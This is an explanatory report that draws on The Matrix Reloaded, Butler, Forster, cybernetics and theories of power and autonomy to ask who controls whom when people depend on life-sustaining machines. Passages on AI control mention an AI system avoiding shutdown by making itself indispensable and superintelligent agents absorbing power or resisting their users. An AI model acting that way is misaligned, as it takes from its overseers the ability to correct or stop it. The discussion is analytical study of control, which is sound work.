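# Who Controls Whom When People Depend on Machines for Power, Heat, Food and Air

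## What is the question, and where does it come from?

People in cities depend on machines for power, heat, water and food, and people in mines and submarines depend on them for air too. They can switch these machines off, but many of them would not live long afterwards. The machines, in turn, would not run long without people to fuel and repair them. Philosophers and social theorists have used theories of control, personal autonomy and power to examine who controls whom in this arrangement. The best-known popular version of the question is a short conversation in *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), the second film in a trilogy by Lana and Lilly Wachowski.

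### The conversation on the engineering level

In the film, most humans lie unconscious in pods while machines feed a simulated world into their brains. The free humans live in Zion, a city so deep underground that they can't let in outside air, and an army of machines is digging towards it. The production designer Owen Paterson, quoted in Simon Gray's article on the filming, describes Zion as a cylinder 7,000 feet deep with room, in theory, for 250,000 people, all of whom rely on a single engineering level. The city draws its power from magma, according to American Cinematographer.

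One night an elderly councillor, Hamann, takes the film's hero, Neo, down to see the machinery. Hamann says he likes to remember that "this city survives because of these machines", while other machines are coming to kill everyone in it. He thinks the free people of Zion are, in a way, plugged in too. Neo objects that people control these machines, not the other way round. Hamann agrees and calls the reverse idea nonsense, but wonders what control is. Neo answers that people could shut the machines down if they wanted to. Hamann agrees that they could even smash them to pieces, but says they would have to consider what would happen to their light, heat and air. Neo asks whether his point is that people and machines need each other, and Hamann replies that he has no point.

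The viewer can build one for him, though. Laid out in steps, the exchange runs:

1. People in Zion can shut the machines down.
2. Whoever can shut a thing down controls it.
3. So people in Zion control the machines.
4. The machines supply the city's light, heat and air.
5. People in Zion have no other source of these and would die without them.
6. So they cannot afford to shut the machines down.
7. An ability that one cannot afford to use is not control.
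8. So the ability in step 1 does not show that people control the machines.

Neo asserts the first three steps. The rest reconstruct Hamann's reply, though he never says steps 5 and 7 aloud. Neo accepts steps 4 to 6, and more or less states them himself when he says that each side needs the other. So the two men agree on the facts about life in Zion and disagree only about steps 2 and 7, which concern whether an ability counts as control if using it would be disastrous.

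Step 8 removes only Neo's reason for thinking that people are in control. They may still be in control for another reason, for instance because they decide hour by hour what the machines do. Nor does it follow that the machines control the people, an idea Hamann himself dismisses. Steps 4 to 6 also concern shutting down all the machines at once. An engineer can stop one pump for repair with little harm while the others carry the load, and to that extent the people of Zion can use Neo's ability to shut machines down every day.

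Viewers took sides over the scene in much the same way. In the Physics Forums thread *What is the true nature of control?*, a poster called maximus defended a strong form of step 2, that whoever has the power to destroy an object controls it. One reply traced that definition to Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* and gave a counterexample: oxygen destroys iron by rusting it, but nobody thinks that oxygen controls iron. Another poster held that each side controls the other, since the people of Zion would destroy themselves by destroying the machines. A forum thread carries no authority, but the rust example is a serious objection to step 2 as maximus put it. Any repair has to include somebody who chooses whether to destroy, and then what that person would lose by choosing matters too.

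### Butler: the servant becomes the master

The worry is much older than the film. In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), the narrator crosses a mountain range into a country that has outlawed most machinery. Butler devotes three chapters to "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded its people to do so. Part of the treatise argues that machines may become conscious even though they have little consciousness now, because molluscs have little too and machines have advanced far faster than animals or plants. Its argument about control does not depend on machines being conscious.

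The treatise starts from the premise that people and machines depend on each other. According to the treatise, humans would die out in six weeks if they lost every machine and everything made by machines, including knives and clothing, along with the knowledge of how to make more. A steam engine, in turn, needs a stoker to fuel it and miners to dig its coal, and machines can reproduce only with human help, much as red clover needs the bumble bee to reproduce.

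The treatise starts from what looks like an even relationship but concludes that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". This happens through competition. A man who takes up a better machine prospers, while one who neglects to improve his machines falls behind and may go hungry. Everyone therefore has good reasons of his own to advance machinery, and the number of people who spend their lives tending it keeps rising. No machine has to want anything for this to happen. Other people do the punishing, since a man who gives up his machines loses out to those who have kept theirs.

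The treatise concedes that human life now depends on machines, and asks people to destroy as many as they can spare, rather than all of them, before machines gain more control over them. The Erewhonians decided to scrap everything invented in the previous 271 years, and civil wars followed. They had settled on that figure after long arguments over whether to keep a kind of mangle that washerwomen used.

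Butler also presents an opponent, a second Erewhonian writer who regards machines as limbs that people keep outside their bodies. On this view, a man with a spade has a longer arm. The objection is a good one, because people cannot do without their lungs either, yet nobody concludes that they serve their lungs. Being unable to give a thing up therefore cannot be what makes it a master. The treatise offers an answer of sorts, that limbs do not need a growing workforce to look after them.

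Butler traced the novel back to "Darwin among the Machines", an article he published under the name Cellarius in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. The article is blunter than the book. In it, Butler proposes an immediate war to the death against all machines, and argues that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun. This goes further than Hamann's unspoken step 7, which is only that people who depend too heavily on their machines to stop them lack one kind of control over them. Butler adds that such people are slaves, which needs a separate argument that the article does not really supply. It is hard to tell how much of this Butler believed, since he was a satirist.

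### Forster: the machine nobody can steer

In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live their whole lives inside one system, the Machine. A woman named Vashti lives underground in a small hexagonal room that has no window, lamp or ventilation openings, yet is full of soft light and fresh air. Buttons bring her food, clothing, a hot bath and the voices of her friends, and almost everyone on Earth lives the same way. Her son Kuno, who has climbed to the surface without permission, tells her that people built the Machine to do their will but can no longer make it do so, and that "if it could work without us, it would let us die".

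People still work on the Machine. Each attendant knows his own part thoroughly but understands less and less of his neighbour's, until nobody understands the whole. A Central Committee announces changes, but Forster remarks that it no more causes them than kings once caused wars. When one change abolishes the respirators people need to visit the surface, few object. According to a summary of Forster, most people have forgotten that humans made the Machine, and they treat it as something mystical whose needs come before their own.

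Then the machine begins to fail. Gasping sounds interrupt the music, the bathwater stinks, and the artificial fruit goes mouldy. People complain to the repair committee, get no remedy, and grow used to each defect. Eventually the committee admits that the repair equipment itself needs repair. The light fades, the air turns foul, and one day the communication system stops everywhere at once. According to the abstract of Forster, Vashti and Kuno die with everyone around them, and only a few outcasts on the surface remain to start again.

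In the Zion scene, Neo and Hamann argue about what their ability to shut the machines down is worth, but no one in Forster's story has that ability. The Machine stops because it breaks, after a long period in which people could neither steer nor repair it. Vashti's neighbours lost the ability to shut it down through comfort and specialisation, rather than having it taken from them by a machine.

These worlds are all invented, and their creators made the point by removing whatever people might have fallen back on. Zion has no surface to retreat to, Forster's committee bans the respirators, and Butler's six-week estimate assumes that people lose their knives and their knowledge on the same day. The stories therefore show that this kind of dependence is conceivable, but judging how close any real city comes to it requires other evidence.

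### The terms

In this report, a *machine* is any built device, or system of connected devices, that uses energy to do a task. A pump is a machine, and so is a power grid. It is not always clear what counts as a machine, as the Erewhonians' trouble with the mangle shows, but the cases that matter here clearly do.

An *essential service* is one whose interruption soon endangers life or health, such as power, heat, water, food or breathable air. The standard test comes from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, whose Committee on Freedom of Association hears complaints about restrictions on strikes. The committee allows a government to restrict or forbid strikes in essential services "in the strict sense", meaning those whose interruption would endanger the life, personal safety or health of all or part of the population. The test suits this subject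 because machines such as power stations need staff to run them, and a strike by those staff can stop a service that other people depend on.

The test is less firm than its wording suggests. The International Organisation of Employers (IOE) points out that no internationally recognised definition of essential services exists, and that some national laws extend the term to services that matter only to the economy. The ILO committee itself says that the answer depends largely on a country's circumstances, and that the concept is not absolute because a non-essential service may become essential if a strike lasts long enough. The committee lists electricity and water supply as essential in the strict sense, but generally not the supply and distribution of food, presumably because shops and kitchens hold stocks, whereas tap water stops when the supply does. The definition therefore depends partly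 on how long a city can go without a service, which is minutes for breathable air and days or weeks for food deliveries.

*Shutdown* means deliberately stopping all or part of a machine or service. The failure in Forster's story doesn't count because it isn't deliberate. Partial shutdowns include the engineer stopping her one pump and a utility cutting off some districts to keep others supplied.

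A *fallback* is another way of getting the service, or a way of running it by hand, that works when the machine is off. An electric heater is a fallback for a gas boiler that has broken down, but it is useless in a power cut. The boiler often is too, since most modern boilers need electricity for their pumps and controls. Whether step 5 of the argument is true depends on fallbacks. Where people have a good one, shutting the machine down causes them only some trouble, and Hamann's reply is much weaker.

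One party depends on another when it needs something from the other that it cannot readily get elsewhere. In *mutual dependence*, each party depends on the other, though not necessarily to the same degree. Neo's remark that people and machines need each other describes mutual dependence but leaves out the degree. Butler's treatise shows how much that omission can matter, since it begins with each side needing the other and ends with one of them in charge.

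### Four possible answers

Neo thinks people are in control because they built the machines, decide what the machines do and can stop them. Anyone who holds this view needs to explain why the consequences of stopping the machines do not matter, or base the claim on something other than the ability to turn them off.

One view is that the machines are in control. "The Book of the Machines" comes close to this view, and so does Kuno. But it is hard to explain how a thing that may want nothing can control anybody. Butler's reply is that competition keeps people serving machines, whatever the machines want. This explains why people behave as they do, but it may not show that the machines are in control.

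*Neither is in control.* People and machines may influence each other with nobody directing the result, as with Forster's committee, which announces changes it did not cause. A more radical version denies that there are two parties. The French sociologist Bruno Latour argued in *We Have Never Been Modern* that society and technology form hybrids which nobody can separate into a human part and a technical part. If he is right, "who controls whom" is a badly formed question. Taylor and Harris discuss his argument in *Digital Matters* (2005), a study of technology and culture that takes "the matrix" as its central image, but they accept only some of it. They keep the older idea that technology has a cumulative direction of its own, which is closer to the second answer.

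*Some people control others through machines.* Neo says that "we" could shut the machines down, but many of the people included in that "we" could not. Hamann, who sits on the city's council, admits later in the same scene that he has no idea how the water recycling works. Somebody on the engineering level presumably does. Whoever can switch off the air supply for 250,000 people has power over both the machine and those people. The power over the people is probably greater, because being switched off does the machine no harm. This fourth answer is compatible with the first, because the engineers could fully control the machines while everyone else in Zion is at the engineers' mercy.

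## What does it mean to control something?

Neo assumes that people control whatever they can shut down, and Hamann doubts it, but neither defines control. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett did, while arguing about free will. He began by separating control from causation. *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (Dennett, 2019) illustrates the difference with ballistic trajectories and remote control. A person who fires a gun causes whatever the bullet does next, but no one can change its course once it has left the barrel. The pilot of a radio-controlled plane can keep correcting its course until it flies out of range.

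In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett says roughly that A controls B if A can put B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. A gas boiler's normal states are off and on, perhaps at several levels of output, and a family with a thermostat controls the boiler if it can get any of these states when it wants them. Being in pieces isn't a normal state, so somebody who can only smash the boiler doesn't control it. Somebody who can only switch it off can put it into only one of its normal states. Dennett's definition therefore rules out maximus's claim on the film forum that whoever can destroy a thing controls it. It also weakens step 2 of Neo's argument, because a shutdown switch gives a person only a small part of the control Dennett describes.

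Under this definition, oxygen doesn't control the iron it rusts, because oxygen doesn't want anything. But the word "wants" leaves it unclear whether a controller needs a mind or only states that function as goals. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) raises this question about AI systems.

Controlling the boiler is also different from controlling the temperature of the house. If a storm breaks the front window, the boiler will still respond perfectly to its controls while the family shivers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes control over outcomes, such as the temperature. It gives the example of a farmer who can't cook and so stays hungry even after a great harvest. It defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the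 sunrise, and the family doesn't control the temperature of the house in July if it would be 20°C anyway.

Neo and Hamann mean different things by control. Neo is thinking of control over the machines, and Hamann of control over the light, heat and air they supply. Shutting the machines down would show that people control them, but it would end people's control over the light, heat and air. Control in Hamann's sense can seem too easy to have, however. Forster's Vashti has it for most of the story, because she sets goals and achieves them, as when she presses a button and gets her bath. Chin and colleagues would answer that a person can keep control at one level while losing it at another, as Vashti does when she controls her bathwater but has no say in what the Machine becomes.

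### How a feedback loop works

No one in the household stands beside the boiler all night. The thermostat does the work by repeating four steps:

1. Somebody sets a goal by turning the dial to 20°C.
2. A sensor measures the temperature in the hall, which is 19°C.
3. The thermostat compares the two and finds the hall one degree too cold.
4. It switches the boiler on, and the radiators warm the hall.

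Then the thermostat measures again. When the hall gets slightly above 20°C, it switches the boiler off, the house cools, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this feedback, because information about the result returns to affect the next action. Like the bullet, a boiler on a simple timer has no feedback. It runs from six until nine whatever the weather.

One person can set a goal while another person or a machine pursues it. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby distinguishes the controller, who chooses the target, from the regulator, which does whatever is necessary to reach it. He showed that a perfect regulator gives the controller complete control over the outcome, whatever disturbances occur. The sleeping family therefore controls the temperature through the thermostat, and does so better than if somebody sat up feeding a fire. So handing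 work to a machine can increase a person's control. Butler's treatise counts the hours that people spend tending machinery but omits this gain in control.

A weakness of this sort of thermostat is that it does nothing until the house gets cold. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), Roger Conant, an American engineer, and Ashby distinguish regulation by error, which waits for something to go wrong, from regulation by cause, which acts on whatever is about to make it go wrong. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain generates heat when its blood cools. But if icy air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold, and its blood gets warmer without cooling first. Some boilers have an outdoor sensor that detects cold in the same way, before the house cools. Regulation by error always leaves some variation in the result, whereas regulation by cause can in principle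 remove it all.

The thermostat may also be too simple a model for some systems. *Homeostasis Control and Causal Models* reports Bechtel and Bich's complaint that the early cyberneticists put too much weight on holding a quantity at a fixed point. Some regulators are better understood as matching energy supply to demand. Operators of a city's power grid have to do both, since they hold the frequency steady by continually matching generation to use.

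### What the loop needs

A loop can control something only if it has enough different responses to deal with what happens. Ashby worked out how many it needs. Suppose the boiler has two settings and there are four kinds of weather. The table gives the indoor temperature for each combination.

| Outside | Low setting (adds 10°C) | High setting (adds 15°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 20°C | 25°C |
| 5°C | 15°C | 20°C |
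| 0°C | 10°C | 15°C |
| −5°C | 5°C | 10°C |

In the two milder kinds of weather, the family can have 20°C by choosing low for the first and high for the second. In the two colder kinds it can't reach 20°C, but it can have 10°C in both by choosing low at 0°C and high at −5°C. That makes two different results over the four kinds of weather, and no other way of choosing gives fewer. Ashby proved that in any table like this one, where no column contains the same result twice, *r* disturbances and *c* responses give at least *r*/*c* different results, which here is 4/2 = 2. With two more settings that add 20°C and 25°C, the family could have 20°C in all four kinds of weather.

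This is the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of possibilities. Measured in bits, or powers of two, the weather has a variety of 2 and the boiler 1, so the results must have a variety of at least 2 − 1 = 1. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* also subtracts a term for buffering, which absorbs disturbances without anyone having to respond. Insulation is a buffer. If it were so good that only two kinds of weather made a difference indoors, the boiler's two settings would be enough.

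The law concerns only the number of different results, not whether they are pleasant. A real family would use the high setting in all the cold weather and accept 15°C on some nights and 10°C on others, which is more varied but warmer. Ashby also took the law rather far when he concluded that Hitler's control over Germany, so far as it meant regulation, "amounted to just 1 man-power, and no more". His own account of controllers and regulators shows how one person can achieve more than that, by setting a few targets and leaving thousands of others to meet them. Councillor Hamann can't explain how the city he governs recycles its water, but he can still have some control over the recycling if the engineers can regulate it and will take instructions from the council.

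The engineers need to know which response suits which situation. Conant and Ashby turned this into a theorem. The title of their paper states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, but they proved something narrower. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the results as predictable as possible, measured by entropy. Suppose that on frosty nights the thermostat chose between high and low at random, so that the house was sometimes warm and sometimes chilly. Shifting the choice towards whichever result was already more common overall would make the results more predictable, so the random thermostat isn't optimal. An optimal regulator must therefore always produce the same result for a given state of the system, and the simplest way to do that is to always give the same response to that state. Conant and Ashby call this matching of responses to states a model.

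Such a model can be much simpler than an understanding of the system. A list reading "frost, high; no frost, low" would qualify. A thermostat that held the house at exactly 5°C all winter would be optimal by the theorem's measure, which covers how predictable the temperature is but not whether it is a good one. Still, the theorem bears on a common argument. In the *Executive summary* of Keep the Future Human, the American physicist Anthony Aguirre asks how people could control an AI system that they can neither understand nor predict. The family doesn't understand combustion but controls its heating anyway, because the model it needs is in the thermostat. The family would need more than that model if the thermostat failed, or if someone had built it to serve a different purpose.

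Control also depends on acting in time. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in a 1960 article on automation that people may lose effective control of their machines by being too slow. By the time a driver has noticed the danger and tried to stop, the car may already have hit the wall. How fast people must act depends on how quickly the harm comes. A well-insulated house whose boiler fails at two in the morning may still be tolerable at breakfast. If the flame goes out while gas keeps flowing, the family has much less time and is probably asleep, so boilers contain a device that closes the gas valve within seconds. The designers made that decision years earlier, and the family has no chance to make it. Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they gave it is the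 one they want.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds the same difficulty in software that acts for people at superhuman speed. An emergency switch may stop the software too late, and some of its actions cannot be reversed.

### From success rates to power

These conditions can be partly met, so control comes in degrees. *The contours of control* measures an agent's control by how often it would succeed across a large and well-chosen set of possible circumstances, whether or not they have occurred. A family that has kept its house at 20°C through ten mild winters still has poor control over the temperature if its boiler could not cope with one severe frost. The same applies to a city whose air supply has never failed, where the choice of circumstances matters a great deal because the deadly ones are rare.

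A success rate still overstates the family's control, since in July the family would score 100 per cent by doing nothing. Chin and colleagues avoid this by excluding foregone conclusions. The American political scientist Robert Dahl, measuring power between people, avoided it by subtracting what they would have done anyway. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), he imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would say that he made them. His idea is that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do.

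Dahl measures A's power over B as *p*₁ − *p*₂, where *p*₁ is the probability that B does something if A acts, and *p*₂ is the probability that B does it if A does nothing. Suppose one of his students, Jones, has a 1 per cent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If a polite request leaves the chance at 1 per cent, Dahl's power over Jones by that means is 0.01 − 0.01 = 0. If a threat to fail Jones raises the chance to 99 per cent, his power by that means is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Power can also be negative. If a son would have stayed at home, but always goes swimming when his father asks him to mow the lawn, the father's power to keep him at home by asking is 0 − 1 = −1.

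Suppose the family pays its gas bill on time with a probability of 0.6, and a letter threatening disconnection raises this to 0.95. The difference, 0.35, is the gas company's power over the family in this one matter and by this one means. The company has that power because the family needs the gas and can't easily get heat elsewhere.

Dahl adds the conditions that the first party must act before the second responds and that there must be some connection between them. The timing condition helps to identify cases where the person who appears to be in control is following someone else. In one of his examples, the president of a company announces policies that everyone obeys, but the head of sales had proposed each of them to him beforehand. Forster's Central Committee is in a similar position, but nobody can identify who originates the policies it announces.

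Dahl used "power" and "control" interchangeably, and he confined his measure to relations between people. Applying it to machines gives odd results. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody in a family stays at home on an ordinary weekday, and that a broken boiler raises it to 90 per cent because somebody has to let the repairer in. The boiler would then have a power of 0.85 over the family, the difference between the two probabilities. The boiler's lack of intentions doesn't lower the figure, because Dahl's measure doesn't depend on intentions. Rain would score just as high for making people carry umbrellas. A change in probabilities can show that machines affect what people do, but calling the effect control requires something more, such as a goal that the behaviour serves.

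He also warned that some comparisons of power have no answer. He could get ten students to attend an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could get about half the drivers near his office to move their cars on time. He thought it was impossible to say which of them had more power, because no valid scale combines the kind of behaviour, the number of people and the change in probability. "Who controls whom?" may be unanswerable for the same reason, if people control one aspect of their machines and the machines, or their owners, control another aspect of people's lives.

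### Steering and stopping

Steering a machine means choosing among the things it can do, and stopping it means making it cease. The family steers its heating with the dial and stops it with the off switch. Someone may be able to do only one of these. If a landlord locks the thermostat at 17°C but lets the tenants switch the heating off, they can stop it but not steer it. In a block of flats with a shared boiler, each tenant may be able to adjust his own radiators but not stop the boiler.

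Neo claims only the ability to stop the machines. That ability is especially important because it still works when steering has failed. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) distinguishes instructing an AI system from controlling it, by which it means the ability to keep or regain command of a situation when instructions no longer work. It singles out unplugging the machine as the instruction that can override all the others.

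Stopping something is a crude everyday way to get what one wants. Dennett told Tufts Now (2020) that "a degree of freedom is an opportunity for control". A degree of freedom is an independent way in which something can vary, such as a joint in a robot's arm. Someone who can only stop the arm cannot use its joints. Yet the thermostat can only turn the boiler on and off, and it keeps the hall close to 20°C all winter. It does so by stopping and restarting the boiler many times a day, and a sequence of stops and starts offers far more possibilities than a single stop. The ability to shut something down briefly and then restart it is therefore already a way of steering it. A total shutdown in Zion could not be used this way, because nobody would be alive to restart the machines.

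Being able to stop a machine protects people only if the machine stops on request and somebody makes the request when it is needed. *Human Control* (2023) includes both requirements in a formal definition. It also points out that a careful person may have no reason to request a shutdown that would do serious harm, so a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar problem for organisations, which may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. Both are about AI, but a family with only one boiler in January is in the same position on a smaller scale.

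### When is human control meaningful?

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners worried that a soldier might approve every strike a machine proposed without really deciding anything. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it by two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires that the system respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Tracing requires that a person can trace what the system does back to at least one person who understands its capabilities and appreciates their own responsibility for it.

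An ordinary thermostat tracks a family's reasons poorly. They want the house warm because they live in it, but the thermostat will also heat it while they are away for a fortnight. One that detects whether anybody is in tracks their reasons better. Tracing may lead to an installer who understands the boiler and accepts responsibility for its safety. There may also be no such person, if the only candidates are a manufacturer that has gone out of business and a landlord who never read the manual.

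A city's machines could meet both of these conditions even if nobody could turn them off, and could fail both even if the city council had an off switch. The conditions are less helpful when people's reasons conflict. A landlord who wants low bills and a tenant with a new baby both have reasons for the thermostat setting they prefer, and a system that tracks one person's reasons will ignore the other's.

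Aguirre's account is stricter about switches. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he argues that superintelligent AI agents would absorb power instead of granting it to the people who build them. He says meaningful human control requires that people can comprehend the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. His earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human* (2023), asked for guarantees that limit what an autonomous system can do.

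The household's heating easily meets all five requirements. The family knows roughly what it does, can change the target, can rely on a maximum temperature, can override the timer, and can turn off the gas. The first four are ways of steering, or of knowing enough to steer, and only the last is about stopping. Aguirre was writing about machines that might resist their users, so it was natural to ask whether the off switch would work. A boiler doesn't resist, and with life-support machines the switch may work perfectly. The difficulty is what happens to people after the machine is turned off.

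### Control in both directions

Most modern boilers need their water at a certain pressure, and many switch themselves off when it falls too low. The display shows a fault code, the radiators go cold, and somebody opens a valve until the pressure gauge is back in the green. This is a feedback loop like the thermostat's, with a goal, a measurement and a comparison, but a person carries out the fourth step, the action. The boiler's electronics therefore keep the water pressure up through the family, even while the family uses the boiler to control the temperature.

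It would be a stretch to say that the boiler controls the family, since the manufacturer set the pressure and the family tops up the water because it wants heat. But control can run both ways at once, and both sides can succeed, when each controls something different. In Mindreadings' *Behavioral Control*, for example, a sheepdog controls where a stray sheep stands, while the sheep controls what it sees by moving so that the dog stays at a certain visual distance from a shoot of grass.

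When two sides try to control the same thing, one usually loses. The forum writer tsvibt (2022) describes a room with a furnace set to 90°F (32°C) and an air conditioner in the window. The room gets hot, and the air conditioner only makes the furnace work harder.

*Physical limits of inference* (2007) proves that no two distinguishable devices can control each other, but it defines control strictly. A device must be able to force an outcome and, at the same moment, correctly answer a question about that outcome. If two devices that answer yes or no controlled each other, the first could be set to make both answers yes, while the second could be set to make its own answer yes and the first's no. Both settings can't succeed, so the devices can't both have control. The paper also defines a weaker relation, semi-control, which requires only forcing the outcome and so avoids this clash. Families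 and boilers, or dogs and sheep, don't have to meet the strict standard, because nobody requires their answers to match.

Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, argue that no one can command a social system from outside, and that people can only disturb it and adapt to its response. Chin and colleagues reply that observing a system and shaping the conditions in which it works is much of what they mean by control. I agree with Chin and colleagues about the household, where turning the dial reliably warms the hall. Watson and Brezovec's objection is more convincing for Forster's Machine, where the committee's announcements do not reliably produce anything.

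The accounts give different verdicts on a city such as Zion, whose people can't live without its machines.

| Account | Who is in control in such a city? |
|---|---|
| Dennett | Engineers who can put the machines into any of their normal states control them. People who can only smash them do not. |
| Chin and colleagues | The people are in control if they can choose how much light, heat and air they want and reliably get it. A total shutdown would end that control. |
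| Ashby, Conant and Wiener | Whoever sets the targets is in control, provided that the system has enough responses, a good enough model and time to act. |
| Dahl | The engineers have power over the residents to the extent that they can change what the residents do. He does not apply the measure to machines. |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | People have meaningful control if the machines respond to their reasons and somebody understands and answers for them. An off switch is not essential. |
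| Aguirre | People need to be able to understand, redirect, limit and override the machines, and to shut them down in an emergency. |

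## Can a person who depends on a machine be autonomous?

Hamann called the free people of Zion plugged in, and some real people are physically connected to machines that keep them alive. A person with motor neurone disease, which destroys the nerves that work the muscles, may spend more than twenty hours a day on a ventilator, a machine that pushes air into the lungs. A person whose kidneys have failed may need haemodialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood several times a week. If such people can govern their own lives, needing a machine to survive doesn't by itself rule out autonomy.

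### Three senses of autonomy

Personal autonomy is a person's capacity to govern their own life by values they accept. Engineers use "autonomy" to mean a machine's capacity to operate without step-by-step human instruction. Cavalli's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* contrasts the engineered autonomy of intelligent machines with the self-mastery that people expect of one another. A ventilator has a modest amount of engineered autonomy, since it delivers breaths all night while everyone in the house is asleep. This adds to its user's personal autonomy, because if somebody had to work the machine by hand for every breath, neither person could do much else.

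The third sense concerns technology as a whole. In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Winner (1977) uses the title for every view that technology is "somehow out of control by human agency". In the theories he examines, technology develops in its own direction and at its own speed, whatever people want. Winner calls the idea bizarre on the surface and asks why so many intelligent people have held it. He explains "autonomous" through Immanuel Kant, for whom a will is autonomous when it follows moral laws that it gives itself, and heteronomous when outside laws rule it. If technology is autonomous, the outside law it has escaped would seem to be human will. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, Winner's main source for the idea, concluded that people can have no autonomy in the face of technical autonomy. Ellul was writing about the whole body of technical methods. The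 ventilator would be a counterexample only if his claim also covered single machines.

Doug Hill defended a weaker claim in a January 2012 essay for the blog Cyborgology. He uses the term "de facto technological autonomy" for a situation in which people could in theory detach themselves from the systems they depend on, but in practice can't, because the disruption would be unbearable. He argues that detaching is hard partly because technologies depend on one another, as cars depend on roads, fuel and traffic signals. People also commit themselves to these networks gradually, without seeing how hard it will be to leave, and most of them couldn't repair what they use.

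Hill's claim resembles steps 4 to 6 of Hamann's argument, but his main example is much milder than Zion. In a second essay for Cyborgology, a few months later, he discusses Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. Officials were warning that without nuclear power large employers would leave and the economy would collapse, so Hill thought the country might have no choice but to restart its reactors. Yet by his own account all 54 were offline when he wrote, so Japan was already doing without nuclear power, at an economic cost. The phrase "in practice cannot" therefore covers choices that range from expensive to fatal.

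Hill also infers too quickly that people who can't give up a technology can't control it. A family that can't do without its boiler in January can still set the temperature.

### Two accounts of governing oneself

The American philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin explained personal autonomy by how a person's desires relate to one another. Frankfurt's best-known example is a drug addict who wants the drug but wishes that he didn't. His desire for the drug is first-order, and his wish not to have that desire is second-order, a desire about a desire. When he takes the drug, he acts on a motive he rejects. On this kind of account, people are autonomous when they act on motives that they endorse on reflection. This test doesn't depend on how their lungs work, so a ventilator user who wants to go on living, and on reflection is glad to want it, passes as well as anyone else.

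People may come to endorse circumstances they cannot change. Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024), in *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, describe this as the problem of adaptive preferences. Somebody who has grown up with a demeaning stereotype may want only what it allows her, and may endorse those wants when she reflects on them. Her first-order and second-order desires agree, but only because she has adapted both to her situation.

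Relational accounts of autonomy try to deal with this by looking at the people around her. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, whose *Relational Autonomy* appeared in 2000, did most to establish these accounts in Western philosophy. According to Kempt and colleagues, the older view was that people can form good relationships because they are already autonomous. Relational theorists hold that people become autonomous partly through their relationships, which teach them to reflect and help them form their own desires. On this view, depending on others is a normal condition of self-government, and what matters is whether a relationship supports a person's judgment or overrides it. Theorists still disagree about which outside influences are legitimate.

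Kempt and colleagues argue that machines can also be part of the relationships that support autonomy, especially when the people around someone are oppressive. They mean interactive machines that prompt a person to reflect, and they warn against treating these as equal to human company. A ventilator can't prompt reflection, but it contributes in a more basic way by helping many users sleep better and wake without a headache.

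Some people reject both accounts and think that dependence is itself a loss of autonomy. In *Technical Difficulties*, Dustin Gray (2020) argues that people hand their autonomy to modern technology in exchange for convenience. He imagines Jack, who leaves his smartphone at home and gets lost on the way to work, and Jill, who can't get a job as a receptionist because she has never used a computer. Jack does depend on a machine without a fallback, but Jill's case seems to count against Gray, because she would have more say over her life if she could use a computer. If autonomy required freedom from every external influence, nobody would be autonomous, whether or not they used a ventilator, and the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, whom Cavalli quotes, thought that idea of autonomy a fantasy.

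### What ventilator users report

*Experiences and support needs of patients receiving home mechanical ventilation* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 interview-based and similar studies from eight countries. The studies covered 129 adults who used ventilators at home, through a mask or an opening in the windpipe, and 121 relatives. The reviewers rated their confidence in each of their five main findings as moderate.

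Many users had little say at the start. One recalled that there was "no deciding" and that they just had to accept it. Another had to consider ventilation just after being diagnosed. This would count as a failure on both accounts of autonomy, because a person in shock who knows little about the options can hardly endorse one, and the doctors weren't helping enough.

It is harder to judge whether a later change of mind is autonomous. A patient with motor neurone disease said that their present condition would have seemed unbearable five years earlier, but that they could live with it and enjoy life. People ordinarily learn what they value by trying something and changing their minds, though a sceptic could call this patient's change an adaptive preference. Some users also expect to reconsider, so they have not simply resigned themselves. One refused to decide in advance when to stop ventilation,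 expecting to feel differently when the time came.

Ewers and Lehmann (2022) interviewed 27 ventilator patients and nine relatives in Germany for *The Devices Themselves Aren't the Problem*, one of the studies that Fan and colleagues reviewed. One patient answered through an eye-controlled tablet, which took almost four hours. People generally trusted the ventilators once they had got used to them, but they complained about wrong deliveries, poor instruction and suppliers who lost interest after the first weeks. One man had slept only on his left side for years because his tube was too short. He and his wife thought nothing could be done, and none of the professionals had noticed. A longer tube would have given him more freedom without making him any less dependent on the machine.

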